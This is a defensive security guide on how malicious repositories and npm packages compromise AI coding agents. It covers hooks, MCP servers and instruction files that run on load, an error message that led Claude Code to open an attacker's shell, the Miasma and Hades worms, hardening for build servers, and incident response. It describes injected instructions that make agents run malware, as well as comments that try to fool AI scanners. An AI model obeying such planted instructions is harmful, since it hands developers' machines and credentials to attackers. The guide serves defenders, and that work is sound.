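Anthropic declined the TrustFall report because it treats the user's answer to the trust prompt as consent. That argument is much weaker on a build server, where nobody sees the prompt. The operator could still be responsible, since someone chose to run the agent on unreviewed code, but a safe default would protect operators who didn't know that a pull request could start a program.

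According to Anthropic's current documentation, headless runs load project servers without asking, so operators should assume that the attack works unless they have blocked it. The action may have changed since May, and operators can check its release notes.

Claude Code has a safer mode for these jobs. Anthropic's *CLI reference* describes `--bare`, which skips the search for hooks, skills, custom commands, subagents, plugins, MCP servers, saved memory and `CLAUDE.md`. Anthropic recommends it for build servers and scripts that need the same result on every machine. Elsewhere, Anthropic presents it mainly as a way to start faster, so an operator could easily miss that it also improves security. Without `--bare`, a headless run loads the same context as an interactive session.

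### Keeping a pull request's configuration out

The most reliable arrangement is to run the agent in a copy of the main branch and give it the proposed change as text. The contributor's configuration files then never exist in the folder that the agent searches. These commands, run in a full clone, review pull request 123:

```
git checkout --detach origin/main
git fetch origin pull/123/head
git diff --no-ext-diff --no-textconv \
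  origin/main...FETCH_HEAD > /tmp/change.diff
claude --bare --setting-sources user -p \
  "Review this change for mistakes." < /tmp/change.diff
```

The model still reads everything in the change, including any hostile instructions, so the job should have few permissions. Adding `--permission-prompts none` makes Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise wait for approval. The job's GitHub token should be read-only, and a separate job can post the review as a comment.

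If the agent needs the team's instructions, the job can add the text of the main branch's `CLAUDE.md` with `--append-system-prompt`. The instructions then come from a version the team has reviewed, even if the pull request changes the file.

Some jobs have to check out the proposed code, for example to run its tests. `--bare` and `--setting-sources user` are still worth using there, but the tests can run any code. Utevsky advises assuming that an attacker can take over any build machine that runs Claude Code on a pull request.

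The job should therefore have no deployment keys, signing certificates or production credentials. The agent's own model key is also a secret, so the tests should run in a different job without it. Each job needs a fresh machine.

When a pull request from a fork triggers a job, GitHub normally withholds the repository's secrets, including the model key. This tempts teams to switch to the `pull_request_target` trigger, where secrets are available. With that trigger, GitHub takes the job's definition from the main repository, but if the job then checks out the contributor's code, it has both the secrets and the contributor's `.mcp.json`. Jobs for pull requests from branches in the same repository usually get the secrets anyway, so a colleague's stolen account is enough for an attack.

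A team can also refuse changes to agent configuration from outside contributors. The following check fails if a pull request touches the listed files, or if Git can't complete the comparison:

```
git diff --quiet origin/main...FETCH_HEAD -- \
  ':(icase)*.mcp.json' ':(icase)*.claude*' ':(icase)*.codex*' \
  ':(icase)*.agents*' ':(icase)*.cursor*' ':(icase)*.gemini*' \
  ':(icase)*.vscode*' ':(icase)*.github*' \
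  ':(icase)*.devcontainer*' ':(icase)*agents*.md' \
  ':(icase)*claude*.md' ':(icase)*gemini*.md'
```

The patterns are deliberately broad. They ignore case, match files in subfolders, and match a symbolic link named `.claude` to another folder. The team should add a pattern for the folder that holds its hook scripts. The check has to finish before any job starts an agent, because a failed check can't undo what a program has already done. Colleagues' changes to these files can go through the team's usual configuration review.

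Utevsky also recommends that teams pin `claude-code-action` to an exact commit, since a change to the action would run with the job's secrets. If a pipeline can't work without a full headless session, Utevsky recommends running it only after a reviewer has merged the proposed change.

The runner also needs its own managed policy, because the policy on developers' laptops doesn't apply to it. The `--strict-mcp-config` option also keeps project servers out, but the job shouldn't use it if the team installs `managed-mcp.json` on the runner, because Claude Code won't start with both.

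### The apparently clean repository

Turning off automatic loading doesn't stop the model from reading the project. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug expects it to read the documentation, source comments and test output, any of which can contain instructions. The model can also read the instructions in an AGENTS.md that the harness skipped, by later opening it as an ordinary file.

Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated the problem in June 2026 in *Clone this repo and I own your machine*. The researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. This gave an attacker's server an interactive shell on the developer's computer, which let the attacker run commands there.

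The attack looked like ordinary troubleshooting. Claude Code read the project's setup notes and hit an error. According to SecurityWeek, the error message included a recommended initialisation command, and the agent ran it. That command started a setup script, which fetched a value from a DNS record and executed it. DNS translates domain names into network addresses, but its records can also hold free text. The attacker could change the value at any time without touching the repository.

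None of the switches for project configuration would have stopped this attack, because it didn't need a hook, a skill or an MCP server, and the harness didn't start the hostile command by itself. A user who approved each command would have seen only a routine initialisation step. A deny rule for download tools such as `curl` wouldn't have matched, because Anthropic applies these rules to the command as written, not to what it does later.

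The repository's setup script fetched text from a DNS record and ran it, which gave control to whoever wrote that text. A reviewer who opened the script should have rejected it for that reason, without knowing what the record contained. 0DIN is therefore too generous when it says the repository contained no malicious code and that every file was dull enough to pass a review. Its description is true only of the final command, which was never in the repository. The harder problem is that the agent had no reason to open the script before running a command that the project recommended.

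A project's error messages are no more trustworthy than its README, because the same person may have written both. For an unfamiliar project, the user can ask the agent to list the setup steps without running them, then read each script those steps would run. The steps are best run on a disposable machine. A sandbox that allows connections only to a short list of hosts would probably also have blocked the shell's connection to the attacker.

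Starting in bare mode is still worthwhile for a first look at a project. It prevents commands from running before the model has read anything, so the user has a chance to notice a strange setup step. But a user who then asks the agent to "get this running" gives the project's author much of the access that those commands would have provided.

### What a team gives up

The switches disable useful configuration along with the dangerous kind. A shared hook may format code or stop someone from committing a password, and a project skill may explain how to publish a release. If a team blocks these without replacing them, developers will look for ways around the policy. An administrator can move the few that matter into managed settings, where they keep working.

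Some of the losses are hard to notice. Anthropic warns that a blocked server can disappear with no indication that policy blocked it, so developers may waste time trying to repair it. Turning on `allowManagedHooksOnly` also disables Claude Code's `/goal` command and removes personal status lines. Telling people about these changes before the policy takes effect prevents much of the confusion.

Instruction files are the hardest to give up, because they may tell the agent which tests to run or which folders to leave alone. They also take up space in the prompt, and an outdated instruction can send the agent in the wrong direction. A team can measure whether its own file is worth keeping:

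1. Choose ten or more finished tasks from the project's history that have reliable tests.
2. Run the agent on each task several times with the instruction file and several times without it, using the same model, permissions and starting commit.
3. Compare how many tasks pass their tests, how long they take and what they cost.

A test of an instruction file's effect should keep everything else the agent loads the same. Bare mode also removes skills and MCP servers, so comparing it with an ordinary session wouldn't show the effect of the instruction file alone.

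If the file helps, the team can keep the lines that state facts the agent can't easily find, such as an unusual test command, and delete general advice. A short file is also much quicker to review. For outside projects, the team can leave automatic loading off at first, read the file, and copy in the few instructions it needs.

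## Detecting and cleaning up after a malicious file has loaded

A hostile file has often already run by the time anyone notices it. Victims and security companies published detailed analyses of several attacks in 2026, so responders know fairly well what to look for. They also know that revoking a stolen token immediately, the usual first reaction, can trigger further damage.

### The Miasma worm

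On 3 June 2026, the Miasma worm pushed the same commit to five repositories belonging to the developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu within 49 seconds. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes the commit's six files. One was the malicious program, `.github/setup.js`, and the other five served only to start it. They included a session-start hook each for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a Visual Studio Code task that ran when the folder opened, and a file with instructions for Cursor's model to run the program. The fifth made `npm test` run it. Someone who had trusted the project earlier would probably not have been prompted again.

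The worm searched for GitHub, npm, Kubernetes and cloud credentials and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. It then used stolen GitHub tokens to push its files to other repositories. Florescu decrypted the copy in his own project, and *The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026) also lists password managers and the memory of build servers as targets. His npm tokens had expired, so the worm could not publish altered versions of his packages.

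Miasma descends from an older worm, Shai-Hulud, whose source code appeared on GitHub on 12 May, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026). By early June, Miasma had reached npm packages from Red Hat, where Microsoft (2026) counted 32 altered packages in more than 90 versions. On 3 June, the worm also published 57 malicious npm packages in at least 286 versions. SafeDep found 123 infected repositories through GitHub's code search, but there may be more because the search covers only default branches.

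GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June, but that figure is a less certain measure of infection because Microsoft described the removals as temporary while it investigated, according to TechRadar. The evidence of theft is firmer. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) reports about 88 encrypted collections of stolen data in two hijacked GitHub accounts. Fogel, who works for Pillar Security, studied Hades, a variant that appeared days after the attack on Florescu.

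On 4 August, a related worm spread after an attacker took over the account behind the npm packages `keyv` and `cacheable`. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) reports that it reached more than 440 packages and that hooks for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code were also added to the source repository. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes another variant on 8 October that targeted Claude's configuration files along with Kubernetes and AWS credentials.

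### Packages that carried session-start hooks

On 13 May 2026, before Miasma appeared, SafeDep discovered a smaller campaign that also used agent hooks. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* lists five packages with names similar to those of real packages, such as `auth-javascript`. Each had a 4.5 MB program in a `.claude` folder. The program ran during installation, and a settings file in the same folder defined a session-start hook to run it again.

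OSV's public record, *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)* (2026, MAL-2026-3648), includes only the three packages from one of the two publishing accounts. It attributes them to a campaign called IronWorm, whose malware steals developer credentials and cryptocurrency wallets and spreads through stolen accounts.

SafeDep reports that the hook ran at every Claude Code session in an affected project, but it would normally take effect only if someone started Claude Code inside the package's folder or copied the settings file to the project's root. This is because npm puts a package in its own folder under `node_modules`, whereas Claude Code reads shared settings from the folder where the session starts. Installing the package ran the program whether or not the hook took effect.

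Another package, `claude-cup`, installed hooks that ran on every tool call in Claude Code. According to Amazon's analysis in OSV's *Malicious code in claude-cup (npm)*, the package read cloud credentials, SSH keys and shell history from every user's home folder on the computer.

### Why removing the package is not enough

`npm uninstall` deletes a package's own files but leaves any hook that the package wrote to the project's `.claude/settings.json` or to the user's own settings. If the hook starts a copy of the malware stored elsewhere, the next agent session runs the malware again. Reinstalling the agent may not help either, because an installer usually keeps the user's settings.

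One infection can leave many such entries. According to Tenable, Miasma searches the whole home folder for agents' settings files. Fogel found that Hades looks for the configuration of fourteen agents and similar tools. A developer who cleans only the project where the infection began may therefore restart the malware from another project or agent.

Git can also bring the files back. A developer who deletes an infected folder and clones the project again gets the same hook if the malicious commit is still on the branch. In an update on 10 June, Florescu wrote that most of the repositories the worm hit were still infected a week later.

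Stolen credentials can keep working even after a machine is wiped. Florescu (2026), in *Miasma worm, Part 2*, traced the attack on his repositories to a GitHub token created on 17 January. He had erased and reinstalled both of his laptops in mid-May, but that did not revoke the token, and the attacker used it on 3 June. He suspects that a compromised package stole it but could not prove which one.

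### What monitoring can observe

Security software on a computer can record which program started which. For Miasma's hook in Claude Code, the record would look roughly like this:

```
claude
  sh
    node .github/setup.js
      bun run /tmp/p4k9.js
        gh auth token
```

Miasma downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, from its official source and used it to run the main part of the malware. This avoided monitoring built around Node.js. The last command prints the user's GitHub token.

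Each of these steps can also occur in ordinary work. Datadog Security Labs recommends combining several signals, because legitimate Git and MCP activity makes any one of them unreliable:

| What to record | What is suspicious | Why it can be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Parent program | The agent started a shell, Python or Node.js | Agents do this throughout the day |
| Full path of the program | A familiar name, such as `git`, runs from the project folder | Some projects include their own tools |
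| Working folder and script | The script is in a newly cloned project | So are the project's tests |
| Time | The program started before the first prompt | Approved hooks and MCP servers do too |
| Network destination | A new program uploads data | Developers upload code to GitHub all day |

The destination of network traffic was especially weak evidence in these attacks. Miasma uploaded stolen data to GitHub, and Hades sent extra requests to Anthropic's real API so that its traffic would resemble an agent's. A much stronger alert would require several events together, such as a script from a new project starting before the first prompt, downloading another program and then requesting a GitHub token.

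Even a good alert may come too late to prevent theft. In a related attack through Microsoft's `durabletask` package, StepSecurity observed that less than four seconds passed between loading the package and stealing credentials. Monitoring can stop a program that fast only by blocking it automatically. Monitoring records are still valuable afterwards because they show when the exposure began.

The agent's conversation log may show nothing unusual, because it mainly records what the user asked and what the model did. It may leave out hooks and MCP servers, which the harness starts itself. Editor tasks don't involve the agent at all. Miasma's instruction file for Cursor relied on the model to issue the command, so the command should appear in the log. A clean log is therefore some evidence against an attack through the model but almost none against a hostile hook.

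Malware with the user's rights can also delete local logs, and IronWorm hides its processes and connections on Linux. Records that the computer sends elsewhere, such as firewall logs, are harder to tamper with.

### A trap for anyone who revokes a token

Several of these worms install a background service, `gh-token-monitor`, that uses the stolen token to contact GitHub every minute. If GitHub rejects the token, the service runs a command that, in Shai-Hulud's published source code, deletes the user's home folder. Marinho warns that in the August version the attacker could choose a different command, so nobody can know in advance what it will do.

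Disconnecting the computer does not trigger the service, because it acts only after it receives a response from GitHub. Waiting for the service to expire is a poor plan because the attacker can use the token in the meantime. Datadog and Marinho report that the service stops after 24 hours, while Fogel reports about 72 hours for Hades.

Marinho recommends cleaning the computer before revoking anything, which protects the files but gives the attacker more time. In Florescu's case, the worm began changing his repositories about 25 seconds after an attacker's storage repository appeared. If cleaning would take hours, it seems better to revoke the token from another device as soon as every affected computer is offline. Those computers need to stay offline until someone has removed the service or erased the disk, because the service would detect that the token had been revoked as soon as it reconnected.

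### The response in order

1. **Isolate the computer.** Turn off Wi-Fi and unplug any network cable, but leave the computer running, because its memory may contain evidence. Do the same with every other computer that opened the project. On a virtual machine, disconnect the network from outside. Use a clean device for everything that needs a connection.

2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the disk if possible, or at least the project, the agent's settings and logs, the list of running processes and the folder `~/.config/gh-token-monitor/`. That folder can contain a file called `started_at`, which helps to date the infection. Never open the copy in an editor that runs tasks or in a coding agent. Some Hades files include comments meant to make an AI scanner call them clean or refuse to examine them.

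3. **Search beyond the project.** Check the user's own settings and every other repository on the computer. It is best to search a read-only copy of the disk from a clean machine, since malware may have altered the original's tools. Here the copy is at `/mnt/evidence`:

   ```
   grep -rliE --include='settings*.json' --include='hooks.json' \
     --include='tasks.json' --include='config.toml' \
     --include='.mcp.json' --include='.claude.json' \
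     'SessionStart|folderOpen|mcpServers|mcp_servers' /mnt/evidence
   ```

Many results will be legitimate, so responders need to read the command in each one. They should also search instruction files, skills and package scripts. File hashes are of limited use because SafeDep found a different version of `setup.js` in several of the accounts it examined.

4. **Remove the start-up entries.** Stop the background service first, then delete the hooks, tasks and servers that nobody can explain. On Linux, look in `~/.config/systemd/user`, and on macOS in `~/Library/LaunchAgents`. Known names include `gh-token-monitor` and `update-monitor`, but another attack used `pgsql-monitor`. If the malware definitely ran, rebuild the computer from a clean image, as Marinho advises. Known traces may not be the only ones, and a tool like IronWorm's can hide what remains.

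5. **Revoke and replace every credential within reach.** Start with npm tokens, which can spread a worm to other people's packages, then GitHub, cloud services and build servers. Creating a new token is not enough if the old one still works. Include the coding agent's own login and API keys. In September, The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reported that the worm searched 469 places, so a short list of familiar files will miss some.

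6. **Check what the attacker published.** Look for unfamiliar repositories, package versions, build jobs and cloud activity under the developer's accounts. A valid signature or build record does not clear a package, because `keyv` 6.0.0 passed that check. The legitimate build system had faithfully built code that was already malicious.

The last check has to cover every branch. Florescu found the obvious commits on his main branches, then discovered others on side branches that carried his own name and dates as early as November 2023. These commands list every commit that touched the usual files, whatever name or date it shows, without putting the project's files in a working folder:

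```
git clone --mirror git@code.example:team/parcel-tracker.git check.git
git -C check.git log --branches --full-history \
  --format='%h %an %s' -- '*.claude/*' '*.gemini/*' \
  '*.cursor/*' '*.vscode/*' '*.github/setup.js'
```

Florescu moved each infected branch back to the commit before the attack, because a commit that reversed the change would have left the malware in the project's history. He also asked GitHub to delete the old commits, because people could still reach them by their hashes. If colleagues have added work since the attack, the team has to copy that work onto the clean branch.

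A project needs a second administrator for this step. GitHub suspended Florescu's account from 4 to 8 June, and during that time he could not remove the malware and it stayed online.

### Deciding which credentials were exposed

Suppose a developer on the `parcel-tracker` team clones an outside library to investigate a bug. Its latest commit contains a worm like Miasma:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
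| 09:02 | The developer clones the library. Nothing in it runs. |
| 09:05 | The developer starts Claude Code in the folder and accepts the trust prompt. A session-start hook starts the malware. |
| 09:06 | The developer types the first request. The malware has already had time to copy credential files. |
| 11:30 | The developer signs in to the team's test account at a cloud provider. |
| 13:00 | The developer unlocks a password manager. |
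| 14:10 | The library's maintainer posts a warning. |
| 14:15 | The developer disconnects the laptop and leaves it running. |

The exposure lasted from 09:05 to 14:15. The first theft probably took seconds, but a background process could have kept collecting credentials. If nobody knows when the hook ran, it is safer to count the exposure from the first time anyone opened the infected version. A developer who cloned that version but never opened it in an editor or agent, and ran nothing from it, does not need to replace their credentials.

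For each credential, the developer asks whether a program with their own rights could have read it during those hours, or could have used something it read to obtain it:

| Credential | Exposed? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token saved by the command-line tool | Yes, the malware can print it | Revoke it |
| SSH key protected by a passphrase | Yes, the file was readable and the key may have been unlocked | Replace it on every server |
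| Cloud login from 11:30 | Yes, the malware may still have been running | End the session and replace its keys |
| Database password stored at the cloud provider | Yes, if the cloud login could read it | Change it, even though it was never on the laptop |
| Deployment key stored on GitHub for build jobs | Yes, if the GitHub token could change those jobs | Replace it |
| Passwords in the password manager | Possibly, because it was unlocked during the exposure | Change the master password and the important logins |
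| Token on a colleague's laptop that never opened the library | No, unless a stolen credential gave access to that laptop | Check the laptop before deciding |

The database password and the deployment key are the easiest to miss. Datadog found that Shai-Hulud used stolen AWS credentials to read secrets across 17 regions. Hades could add a GitHub build job that copied a repository's secrets, then delete the job's traces. The malware also used saved SSH connections to copy itself to other machines, so the developer has to check any server the laptop could reach.

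Access logs can add credentials to the list, since a strange login proves that someone used one. They rarely justify removing a credential, because a thief may not have used it yet. Microsoft's `durabletask` was attacked on 19 May, and its repository was attacked in early June. TechRadar reports that the attacker apparently used the same credentials both times.
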